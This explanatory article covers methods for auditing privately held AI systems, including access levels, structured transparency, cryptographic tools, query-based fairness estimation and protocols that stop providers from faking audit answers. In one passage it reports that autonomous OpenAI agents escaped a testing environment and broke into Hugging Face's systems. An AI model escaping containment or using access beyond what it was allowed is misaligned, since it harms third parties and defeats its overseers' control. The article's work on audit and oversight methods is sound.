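# Auditing AI systems without full disclosure: query-based audits and structured transparency

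## Auditing a system that its owner keeps private

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer assesses an AI system, such as a bank's credit model, a social network's recommendation algorithm or a chatbot, against a stated question or standard. The provider, the company or public body that owns or runs the system, usually keeps most of it private. Outside auditors have two main ways to work within that limit. In a query-based audit, they choose inputs, send them to the system and draw conclusions from its answers. Under structured transparency, the parties agree beforehand who may learn what, when and for what use, and they enforce the agreement through technical and legal arrangements. Many audits combine the two.

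Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, attribute companies' resistance to giving access to concerns about trade secrecy and privacy. A model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, are expensive to create but cheap to copy, and users' records are confidential. The paper adds that even an ordinary API (application programming interface, the channel through which customers' software sends requests to a model) can be enough for outsiders to work out characteristics of the model, extract parts of its training data or train an imitation on its answers. Deeper access increases the risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators who see the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to infer its size and architecture,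 and that those who review several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, suspect that a developer's own employees pose a bigger risk of spreading know-how, because rivals regularly recruit them.

The auditor also needs to keep its test questions private. A provider that sees them can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would then partly measure the model's memory of the test. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that roughly half had been trained on leaked test data. Because questions sent through a provider's API reach the provider as plain text, they propose hiding the questions from the provider and the weights from the auditor at the same time.

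An investigation in 2026 is an example of the bargains that result. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external inquiry, according to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions that the parties had agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

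### Levels of access

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. For example, an auditor of a credit model can submit invented loan applications and note which ones the model approves. Grey-box access might also include the probability of each output, the reasoning text that a language model generates before its reply, or a version of the system without safety filters. White-box access lets the auditor examine or compute on the weights, the activations (the intermediate values between input and output) and the gradients (how much a small change in a weight or an input would change the result).

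Auditors can have white-box access to a model without receiving a copy of it. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which auditors run whatever analysis they like while the model stays on the developer's servers. Of the white-box techniques they list, this arrangement rules out only copying the parameters. Black-box access rules out far more. An auditor who can only query the model can run a test set or write attacks by hand, but cannot use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers disagree about how much that matters for a serious audit.

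Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. An auditor who learns from this material that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data has a good idea which social biases to test for first. Providers can disclose such material in more or less detail, as Charnock and colleagues show with internal test results. The least detailed disclosure is a yes-or-no assurance. For example, OpenAI told METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The most detailed is a complete internal report with transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). Charnock and colleagues also count time as an aspect of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats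 at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Authors draw the boundaries between these levels in different places. A "helpful-only" model, for example, is one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues class access to it as black-box, presumably because the auditor still only sends prompts and reads replies, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as outside-the-box. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the auditor chooses, is a white-box technique for Casper and colleagues but largely a grey-box one for Charnock and colleagues. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, uses "grey-box" for the server logs, system prompts and records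 of an agent's actions that a business holds when it deploys another company's model. A label such as "grey-box audit" is therefore of little use without a list of what the auditor received.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) starts from the information that somebody needs, whereas levels of access describe how far into a system an auditor can see. It defines a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. A secret ballot, for example, tells the public the count without revealing how anyone voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog shows a guard whether a bag holds explosives but reveals nothing about the rest of its contents. OpenMined applied this idea to audits in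 its *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a submission to a United States government agency, arguing that auditors want "access to answers, not data". OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for such arrangements, so it has a stake in their adoption.

The name "structured transparency" came from Eric Drexler, whom Trask and colleagues thank for proposing it. Drexler's later essay *Security without Dystopia* lists simple building blocks for such systems, including a limited "query budget", filters on which questions an inquirer may ask, and permissions that need several parties' agreement. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed a related idea. A file of model weights is information, but on the right computer it is also a tool, and structured access governs what people can do with the tool. Shevlane's example is OpenAI's early release of GPT-3, which approved users could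 reach only through a web interface or an API. The two ideas overlap when a developer lets researchers run tests on a model they cannot download.

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five components, and a single case can illustrate all of them. Suppose a regulator asks whether a lender's credit model treats women and men alike. One possible measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the model *f* returns 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and *A* marks the applicant's group, then

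gap = | P(*f*(*x*) = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*f*(*x*) = 1 | *A* = 0) |.

If a lender's model approves 620 of 1,000 women and 700 of 1,000 men, the gap in approval rates is 8 percentage points. The lender considers the model a trade secret, and the applicants' files contain incomes, debts and court records.

*Input privacy* is the ability to process information without being able to read it. Here the regulator would obtain the gap without seeing the files or the model. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) presents a design close to this. It uses secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods by which several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. According to the summary in the thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), the parties can check a model for fairness without users revealing sensitive attributes,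 such as sex, and without the modeller disclosing the model. The design includes a regulator because running the process among the users alone would take far more computation and require all of them to be online at once.

A result can still reveal information that the computation kept hidden. Suppose the regulator asks for the number of approvals among 500 applicants, then for the number among the same group minus one person. Subtracting the second number from the first reveals the decision on that person. *Output privacy* means protecting against this sort of reconstruction. The lender wants it too, because an outsider with enough answers may be able to imitate the model.

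So far nothing prevents the lender from submitting a more lenient model than the one it uses, or from leaving unfavorable cases out of the file. *Input verification* means evidence of where the inputs came from, such as a digital signature from the credit bureau that supplied the records. *Output verification* gives the regulator grounds to believe that the figure of 8 points came from running the agreed formula on those inputs. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) extends the same concern to models in service, where people subject to a model's decisions may want evidence that those decisions come from the version the auditor examined.

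The fifth component, *flow governance*, covers who can change the rules. If the regulator could replace the fairness calculation with a request for every applicant's income, the other protections would achieve little. One remedy is shared control, where the lender, the regulator and perhaps a consumer group must all approve a new calculation before it runs.

These tools don't determine which calculation the parties should run. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are morally neutral and that one must ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal. A lender and a regulator could perfectly enforce the demographic parity calculation even if demographic parity were a poor measure of fairness.

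### Why handing over the files does not work

The lender could instead give the regulator everything under a confidentiality agreement, but Trask and colleagues identify three difficulties with this. The first is the *copy problem*: whoever receives a copy of some information faces no further technical limit on its use, only the threat of legal or social sanctions afterwards. They do not think any technology can truly solve this problem, but technology can reduce how often somebody has to hand over a copy.

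The *bundling problem* is that people often cannot share one fact without revealing others. A customer who shows a barman a driving licence to prove they are old enough to drink also reveals their name and address. They cannot cut out the date of birth and show only that, because the rest of the card makes the date believable. The regulator has a similar problem. It wants one number, but to trust a number computed in the ordinary way, it would have to look at the model's inputs and decisions, which would reveal everybody's debts.

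A trusted examiner could inspect everything and report only the gap. This creates the *recursive oversight problem*, because the examiner would know more than the regulator and could misuse the information, so somebody else must oversee the examiner. Bluemke and colleagues add an *edit problem*, which is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. For audits this is at least as serious as the other three, since the provider normally stores both the model and the records.

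Trask and colleagues argue that newer tools can solve the recursive oversight problem, because an auditor could check properties of data without access to it. That seems right for an auditor who would otherwise see everything, but the people who make the chips, write the software and decide which data goes in take on part of the auditor's role.

### The tools

A *secure enclave* is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Trask and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses these to derive a private key for signing messages. The chip also generates a new key each time the enclave starts, which encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.

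Encryption would help little if the software inside the enclave sent the data elsewhere, so the parties also need *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware about which software an enclave is running. The statement contains hashes of that software, which are short values that change if anyone alters the code. The regulator checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of the program it has inspected, and releases data only if they match. In the lender's case, the enclave would take in the model and the records and output the gap.

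The parties still have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the company operating the machine will not collude. They also have to trust the lowest layers of the chip's software, which manufacturers keep closed. Even the program they inspected could contain a flaw that removes the protection entirely.

A *commitment* is a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties its owner to a specific model or dataset without revealing it. The lender computes one from the model's weights and a secret random number, and publishes it before the audit. If the lender later presents a different model, its fingerprint will not match the published one. A commitment does not show that the lender uses the committed model on its customers.

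A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The customer in the bar could use one to show that she is over the legal age without revealing her date of birth. The lender could prove that the model behind a published commitment has a gap below 5 points on a particular set of applications, and the regulator could check the proof without receiving the weights. The proof would not show whether those applications resemble the ones from the lender's real customers.

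*Differential privacy* protects outputs, typically by adding a measured amount of random noise to them. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

When ε is small, one person's record barely changes the odds of any result, so a reader of the result can infer very little about that person. The loss of accuracy depends on the size of the groups. Suppose the group sizes are public and the decision on each applicant is secret. With 1,000 applicants in each group, reversing one decision changes the gap between the groups by at most 0.1 percentage points, and at ε = 0.5 the standard method adds noise of 0.2 points on average. A gap of 8 points would still be clear. With 10 applicants in each group, the noise would average 20 points,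 too much to detect an 8-point gap reliably. The ε values of successive answers on the same data also add up, which is one practical reason for a query budget.

### Four questions for any audit

Each of these tools covers only part of the problem, so for every arrangement it helps to ask what the auditor receives, what stays hidden, who must be trusted, and how a dishonest party could still mislead others. The answers differ a good deal even between two versions of the lender's audit.

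| | Black-box queries to the lender's model | Fairness calculation in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor receive? | An approval or refusal for each invented application | The gap, and an attestation of the software that computed it |
| What stays hidden? | The weights, the training data and the real applicants' files | The weights and the contents of the applicants' files |
| Whom must one trust? | The lender, to answer the auditor with the model it uses on customers | The chip manufacturer and the machine's operator not to collude, and whoever reviewed the software |
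| How could a dishonest party still mislead? | The lender could recognise the test applications and answer them with a fairer model | The lender could load a model it does not use, or leave out unfavourable records |

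## Estimating a classifier's fairness from its answers

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. To estimate its demographic parity gap, an auditor needs to know only its decisions and each applicant's group, not who would have repaid. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) began the theory of how many queries such an audit takes. They use the signed gap rather than its absolute value, so it also shows which group the model favours. If *A* = 1 marks men, a value of 0.08 means that the model approves men 8 percentage points more often than women.

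A regulator could also divide one rate by the other, as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" does. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Approval rates of 4% and 8% differ by only 4 percentage points, but the first is half the second.

The simplest audit draws applicants at random from each group, sends their applications to the model and subtracts one approval rate from the other. With *n* applicants per group and true approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₀, the 95% margin of error is about

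1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* ).

For 200 people per group and approval rates near one half, the margin of error is 0.098, or about 10 percentage points. The auditor could observe a gap of 8 points even if the model had no gap. A margin of 2 points requires about 4,800 people per group, or 9,600 queries. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. Theorists write this as O(1/*ε*²) queries for an error of at most *ε*, where O means that the formula gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors.

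The number of people needed does not depend on the size of the model. The same 4,800 per group are enough for a scorecard with ten weights and for a neural network with billions, provided that the applicants resemble the lender's real ones and the answers come from the model the lender uses.

### Certifying later models

Random sampling estimates the fairness of the model that answered the questions, but the lender may replace that model after the audit. Yan and Zhang therefore define a stronger kind of audit, called *manipulation-proof*, whose estimate stays accurate for every model the lender could switch to without changing any answer it gave in the audit. They can leave out other models because the auditor can always resend the old questions and would notice a different answer.

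To run a manipulation-proof audit, the auditor must know the family of models *H* that the lender chooses from, for example all rules that approve applicants whose income exceeds some cut-off. The auditor must also know how the applicants in each group are distributed, which makes it possible to calculate the gap of any candidate model without querying anything. The audit then has three steps:

1. The auditor sends a set of questions *S* and discards every model in *H* that would have answered any of them differently. The models that remain form the *version space*, *H*(*f*, *S*) = { *g* in *H* : *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* }.
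2. The auditor calculates the highest and the lowest gap among the remaining models.
3. If the two differ by at most 2*ε*, the auditor reports the midpoint. Otherwise, the auditor asks more questions.

The version space contains the lender's present model and any later model from the same family that gives the same answers, so the reported midpoint is within *ε* of each model's gap.

Suppose the lender's rule is an income cut-off somewhere between 0 and 100,000 dollars. The auditor asks about an applicant who earns 50,000. If the model approves, the cut-off is lower, so the auditor next tries 25,000, and so on. After seven questions, the range of possible cut-offs is less than 800 dollars wide. If at most 2% of the women and 2% of the men have incomes in that range, the remaining models' gaps differ by at most 2 points, so the midpoint of those gaps is off by at most 1 point. Random sampling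 would need thousands of queries for that precision.

The result is very different when the lender can use any rule. Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the auditor queries 200 of each at random. The model approves half of each sample, so the estimated gap is zero. The lender can then switch to a model that gives the same 400 answers but approves the other 800 men and refuses the other 800 women. The new model approves 90% of men and 10% of women, and repeating the original queries would not reveal the change.

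The definition covers a lender that answers honestly and changes its model later, but not a provider that falsifies its answers during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) examines the problem of falsified answers.

### Choosing the questions

In the cut-off example, the auditor did well by choosing each question in light of the previous answers. Yan and Zhang extend this to any finite family of models. Let *V* be the set of models still possible, and let *V*[*x*, *y*] be those among them that answer *y* to question *x*. The number of further queries needed in the worst case is

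Cost(*V*) = 0 if the gaps in *V* span at most 2*ε*, and otherwise 1 + min over *x* of max over *y* of Cost(*V*[*x*, *y*]).

At each step, the optimal procedure chooses the query that minimizes the number of further queries needed in the worst case. It needs at most Cost(*H*) queries in total. Yan and Zhang prove that any deterministic procedure (one that makes no random choices) limited to fewer queries must be wrong by more than *ε* for at least one model in the family.

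Nobody can run this procedure on a realistic family, because the auditor would have to compute Cost for a vast number of possible sets of models. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can even roughly approximate Cost(*H*).

Their efficient version therefore uses a learning algorithm to guess a model that fits the answers so far. The auditor then searches the family for the models with the highest and lowest gaps among those that agree with the guess on a draft list of questions. If these gaps are more than 2*ε* apart, the auditor adds questions on which at least one of the two models disagrees with the guess, and searches again. Once the gaps are within 2*ε* of each other, the auditor sends the list to the lender. If every answer matches the guess, the audit is finished. If not, the learning algorithm uses the wrong predictions to improve its guess, and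 the process restarts. It can restart at most *M* times, where *M* is the most mistakes the learning algorithm can make. *M* can be as low as log₂|*H*|, where |*H*| is the number of models in the family.

| Procedure | Queries needed | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | O(1/*ε*²) | The model that answered |
| Larger random sample | O(ln\|*H*\| / *ε*²) | That model and any later one in *H* with the same answers |
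| Optimal deterministic procedure | Cost(*H*) | The same, but infeasible to compute |
| Efficient randomised procedure | O(Cost(*H*) · *M* · log(\|*H*\|*M*/*δ*) · log\|*X*\|) | The same, with probability 1 − *δ* |

|*X*| is the number of possible inputs. The second row has the extra factor ln|*H*| because the sample has to represent the applicants well for every model in the family at once. For a lender that can use any rule on 2,000 applicants, |*H*| is 2 to the power of 2,000 and ln|*H*| is about 1,400. The formula then gives more queries than there are applicants.

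Yan and Zhang tried the efficient procedure on two small datasets, one of pupils' school results and one of criminal defendants whom the commercial tool COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. The audited model was a logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features. With 20 to 120 queries, the efficient procedure always left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or standard active learning, which chooses queries to learn the whole model. The efficient procedure's advantage in average estimation error was less clear, and active learning sometimes did better.

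The savings can be large for simple models, even if the auditor only wants to measure the current model. For linear classifiers with *d* features and normally distributed applicants, the number of queries grows roughly with *d* or with 1/*ε*², whichever is smaller. Ignoring constant factors, an audit with 50 features and an error of 1 point takes hundreds of queries instead of ten thousand. The auditor uses the halving method from the cut-off example to find where the decision flips along each feature. For flexible model families, Yan and Zhang prove that there are cases where no choice of queries does much better than random sampling.

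An auditor who knows where the decision flips along every feature can more or less reconstruct the model, so the lender may not welcome such an efficient audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to avoid revealing the model by having the auditor learn only comparisons between members of different groups. In their experiments, several different models still fitted the answers after the auditor had estimated the gap accurately. They also prove that picking a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works. This gives the lender some protection, but the problem can still be easy for a particular model because NP-completeness concerns only the worst case.

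### Models that can fit any data

Yan and Zhang's experiments used only linear models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, asked what happens with the more flexible models that companies commonly use. Their main theorem concerns a family that can produce any pattern of approvals and refusals on the possible inputs. After an audit with question set *S*, the difference between the highest and the lowest possible gap is

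2 − ( P(*x* in *S* | *A* = 1) + P(*x* in *S* | *A* = 0) ).

The formula depends only on the share of each group that the auditor queried. In the example with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the auditor queried 20% of each group, so the range is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, from 80 points in favour of women to 80 points in favour of men. It doesn't matter which 200 women and 200 men the auditor chose, because the auditor can't use one answer from such a model to predict another. No strategy can therefore beat random sampling with the same number of queries in each group. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know the lender's model family, since every pattern of answers is then possible.

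Choosing questions carefully can still protect against a change in one direction. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives a lower bound on how far a lender can raise the gap when the auditor picks the best possible questions. The bound is (*N* − *B*)/*s*, where *N* is the number of decisions the lender would want to reverse, *B* is the number of queries and *s* is the size of the larger group. If the model approves half of each group and the lender wants to favour men, *N* is 1,000 (the 500 refused men and the 500 approved women). If the auditor uses all 400 queries on these people, the lender can still raise the gap by 60 points, instead of 80. But the lender could then move the gap by 100 points in favour of women, so the full range is still 160 points. The bound also assumes that the auditor can pick out the refused men and approved women, which would require already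 knowing the model's answers.

Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor whose sample must accurately estimate the present gap. A sample of refused men and approved women fails to do this because it makes the model look extremely biased against men. With equal numbers of women and men in the sample and a tolerance of 2 points, the possible increase is 79.6 points by their formula, so the auditor loses almost all the benefit of targeting the sample.

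Real model families can rarely fit every possible input. Godinot and colleagues extend the theorem to families that can fit any moderately sized set of answers and still predict well elsewhere, which is called *benign overfitting*. A platform could train such a model to give the answers the auditor expects and optimize it for other aims on the remaining inputs.

To test the link in practice, Godinot and colleagues needed a measure of a family's *capacity*, its ability to fit arbitrary data. They used Rademacher complexity:

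*R* = (1/*m*) · E[ max over *h* in *H* of Σ *σᵢh*(*xᵢ*) ].

Here each *σᵢ* is a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss for one of *m* inputs, and *h*(*xᵢ*) is the model's prediction, also +1 or −1. The formula measures how closely the best model in the family can match the random labels. A value of 1 means the family can fit any labels perfectly, and a value near 0 means it can do no better than chance.

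The experiments covered linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small trees), with 500 combinations of settings in total. The datasets covered 395 school pupils, 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data and 22,268 adults whose income the models classified. Each audit queried a random 10% of the dataset. In all three datasets, the range of possible gaps grew with capacity. Some tree-based models reached the maximum capacity on the pupil and income data, and their range came close to the theoretical maximum of 2. Linear models and perceptrons had a very small range on the two larger datasets, but they became hard to audit on the pupil data because even a simple model can fit a few hundred examples.

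The settings that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, at least on the two larger datasets. An honest company that tunes its model for accuracy may therefore end up with one that an auditor can certify. But a company that wants to escape the audit can choose the settings hardest to audit. In nearly all combinations of model and dataset, this choice lowered the best achievable accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

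That figure compares the most accurate model under each choice of settings, so it does not give the accuracy of the biased model that the company would switch to. The worst case in the theorem is a lender that approves every man and refuses every woman outside the audit set, which would lose the lender a lot of money. The range of possible gaps is therefore an upper limit on the damage, and a company that cares about profit would probably stay well within it.

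None of these experiments involved a large neural network, but the theory leaves little hope of certifying one this way. Large networks can memorise arbitrary labels, and the efficient procedure would require the auditor to train models from the same family repeatedly. An auditor can still estimate the current network's gap with a margin of 2 points, using the usual 4,800 people per group. After the provider updates the network, the auditor must draw a new random sample, because repeating the old questions would only check whether the old answers still hold. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should either get more than black-box access or require certificates from the platform, such as cryptographic proofs of fairness.

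### Stopping when the evidence suffices

If every update calls for a new audit, the number of queries each audit takes matters more. An auditor who only has to decide whether the gap exceeds a legal tolerance can often stop early. A gap of 17 points is obvious long before the auditor has measured it to within 2 points. But the auditor can't run an ordinary significance test after every answer and stop at the first positive result, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

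Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a likelihood ratio instead. After each answer, the auditor finds the pair of approval rates that best explains the data with a gap above the tolerance, and the pair that best explains it with a gap within the tolerance. The statistic is

Λ = log( best likelihood with a gap above 5 points / best likelihood with a gap of at most 5 points ).

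The auditor declares a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, which means the data are 16 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. The auditor declares the model compliant when Λ falls to −1.56, which means the data are almost 5 times as likely under the second. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the result is inconclusive. The thresholds come from a classical test for simpler hypotheses, and the paper does not claim exact error rates for them here.

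One study audited small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute, and repeated each audit 20 times. On the Adult dataset, where one network had a gap of 17.2 points, a sequential test found the violation every time, after an average of 191 queries. On census data from California, where a similar network had a gap of 9.2 points, the average was 2,349 queries. A fixed test with 4,000 queries gave the right verdict in all 20 runs on both datasets, while the sequential test was right in only 75% of runs on the Californian data and inconclusive in the rest. The main benefit of the sequential test is that the auditor doesn't need to know the size of the gap in advance. An auditor who already knew it was 17 points could also have used a fixed test with a few hundred queries.

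The paper also tests two kinds of grey-box access, one to the model's scores and one to its logits. A *score* is the probability the model assigns to a positive decision, and a *logit* is the raw number that the model converts into that probability. Both carry more information than a decision, which is the same for scores of 0.51 and 0.99.

| What the auditor sees | Average queries, Adult (gap 17.2 points) | Average queries, California (gap 9.2 points) |
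|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 191 | 2,349 |
| Scores | 94 | 2,157 |
| Logits | 77 | 708 |

However, the auditor now compares the groups' average scores or logits rather than their approval rates, with a separate tolerance for each measure. Two groups can have the same approval rate but different average scores, so a verdict based on scores is only indirect evidence about decisions. In these four cases, it did agree with the true gap.

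The extra information helped much less with *equal opportunity*, a measure that compares approval rates only among people who deserve a positive decision (here, those who actually earn more than 50,000 dollars). On the Adult data, the same network had an equal-opportunity gap of 7.5 points, not far above the tolerance. An auditor who saw only decisions reached no verdict in 80% of runs, and most audits with scores or logits were inconclusive too. A fixed test on all 3,362 available people found the violation every time. A regulator that adopts sequential tests would need to decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result, because providers whose gap is just above the limit benefit most from such results.

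## Hiding the audit questions from the company being audited

In 2024, Japanese regulators searched for scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram using the Ad Library, a public database of Meta's advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters show that Meta's staff knew about these searches and saw them as a simple test of how well the company was tackling scams. According to the Reuters report (republished in Carrier Management, 2025), the staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and in the last four days they found none.

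Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and that turning away advertisers could lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue. Japan did not introduce the requirement, although the report does not establish that the clean-up was the reason. Meta then compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

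Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removes the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. A deleted advertisement can't defraud anyone, but the regulators were using a few searches to judge how common scams were overall, and after the clean-up those searches were no longer a fair sample. Meta's staff wrote that they wanted to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act over scam advertisements, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission said it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements", according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*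 (2026).

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of the Ad Library and proposes a way to hide the auditor's questions. Augustin Godinot also led the 2024 work on flexible models that are hard to audit. The new protocol deals with a different kind of cheating, in which the provider leaves its model unchanged but sends the auditor false answers.

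### A few false answers are enough

Suppose an auditor sends a lender 400 applications, 200 from women and 200 from men, and fails the lender if the demographic parity gap exceeds a tolerance *ε*. If the lender changes one woman's refusal to an approval, the women's approval rate rises by 1/200, or half a percentage point. Two changed answers out of 400 therefore hide a disparity of one point. In general, the number of answers *m* that the lender must change to pass is

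*m* ≥ ⌈ ( |*d*| − *ε* ) · *n*min ⌉.

Here *d* is the model's real gap on the audit set, *n*min is the size of the smaller group and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A lender with a gap of 8 points and a tolerance of 5 has to change six answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, two would be enough, because each change would move the women's rate by 2.5 points.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include some *check questions*, to which it already knows the answers. Godinot and colleagues call them canaries. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* check questions, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

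P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

The factor *q* is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check question. A provider that recognises one will answer it truthfully. If two of 400 answers are false and the auditor uses 20 check questions, all unrecognisable (*q* = 1), the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 2/400)^20, or about 9.5%. At *q* = 0.8 it falls to 7.7%. Even at *q* = 1, the auditor would need about 140 check questions, more than a third of the audit, for a 50% chance of detection.

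The known answers can come from people who label the cases by hand, or from the provider's own public API. Hand labels are a poor substitute for API answers because they record the correct answer, and a model is often wrong even when the provider reports its output honestly. An auditor who treated every wrong answer as a lie would accuse honest companies. The API gives the answers ordinary users receive, but the provider may log API requests. It could compare the log with the auditor's questions and answer truthfully wherever they match. Real customers who share the decisions they received might be a safer source, as long as the provider can't identify them.

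### Retrieving answers without revealing the questions

The protocol's name is R2esPIR, which stands for "Robust Research audit APIs enabled by Private Information Retrieval". It has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a *candidate set*, a list of inputs much longer than the audit needs, such as 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole list, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a *digest* of the table. The digest is a commitment, so it fixes the answers without revealing them.
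3. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random, without telling the provider which ones, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 answers and decides whether the provider passes.

The list has to be longer than the audit set because both sides know what is on it. If it held only the 400 audit questions, the provider would know that all of them were in the audit, and retrieving the answers secretly would achieve nothing. With 2,000 applications on the list, the provider has to decide on any false answers before it can know which applications are in the audit.

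The third step uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without its operator learning which entry. R2esPIR uses a version based on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the provider has stored its answers to six applications in a small table, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal:

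| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The auditor wants the answer in row 2, column 2. It writes a 1 for that column and a 0 for each of the others, which gives (0, 1, 0), and encrypts each number separately. The encryption includes randomness, so the provider can't tell an encrypted 1 from an encrypted 0.

The provider multiplies each row of its table by the encrypted list and adds up the products. Row 1 gives 1×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, and row 2 gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1. The provider sees neither result, because the sums are encrypted too. It must also process the whole table for every request, so it can't learn the auditor's choice from the work it does. The auditor decrypts the results, (0, 1), and reads the second one.

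In this example, the auditor also receives the answer in row 1. Godinot and colleagues write that the auditor learns nothing beyond the answers in the audit set, but the multiplication they describe returns a whole column. Standard private information retrieval protects only the person asking. A provider worried about someone imitating its model would want the *symmetric* variant, which also protects the rest of the database.

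R2esPIR uses an existing scheme called VeriSimplePIR, which lets the auditor check that every response came from the table used to compute the digest. The provider therefore can't change its answers once the retrievals have begun. The table itself could still contain false answers, so the auditor also needs check questions.

The retrieval itself takes little time and data traffic. One retrieval from a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. One from an 8 GiB database took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These times exclude preparing the table and the digest, and running the model on the longer list.

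With a stronger form of encryption, the auditor could send encrypted applications to the model itself, without a shared list. A neural network would then have to compute on encrypted data at every layer, often using approximations of its usual operations. Godinot and colleagues think this requires too much computation for now and describe the shared list as a pragmatic compromise.

### How much the hiding helps

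A provider that doesn't know the audit set has to make its answers look fair on most of the samples that the auditor might draw. Theorem 1 in the paper gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

*m* = ⌈ ( |*d*| − *ε* + √( 2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*min ) ) · *N*min ⌉.

The gap *d* now refers to the whole candidate set, and *N*min is the size of the smaller group in that set. The formula multiplies by *N*min, which is larger than the group size in the earlier formula. It also adds a safety margin that the earlier one lacked (the square root), in case the auditor's sample happens to look less fair than the whole set.

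Suppose the provider wants to hide one point with 95% confidence, and the auditor draws 200 women and 200 men from lists of 1,000 each. The safety margin is 20.9 points, so the provider changes 220 of its 2,000 answers. Twenty unrecognisable check questions would catch the provider about 90% of the time, compared with 9.5% in the ordinary audit.

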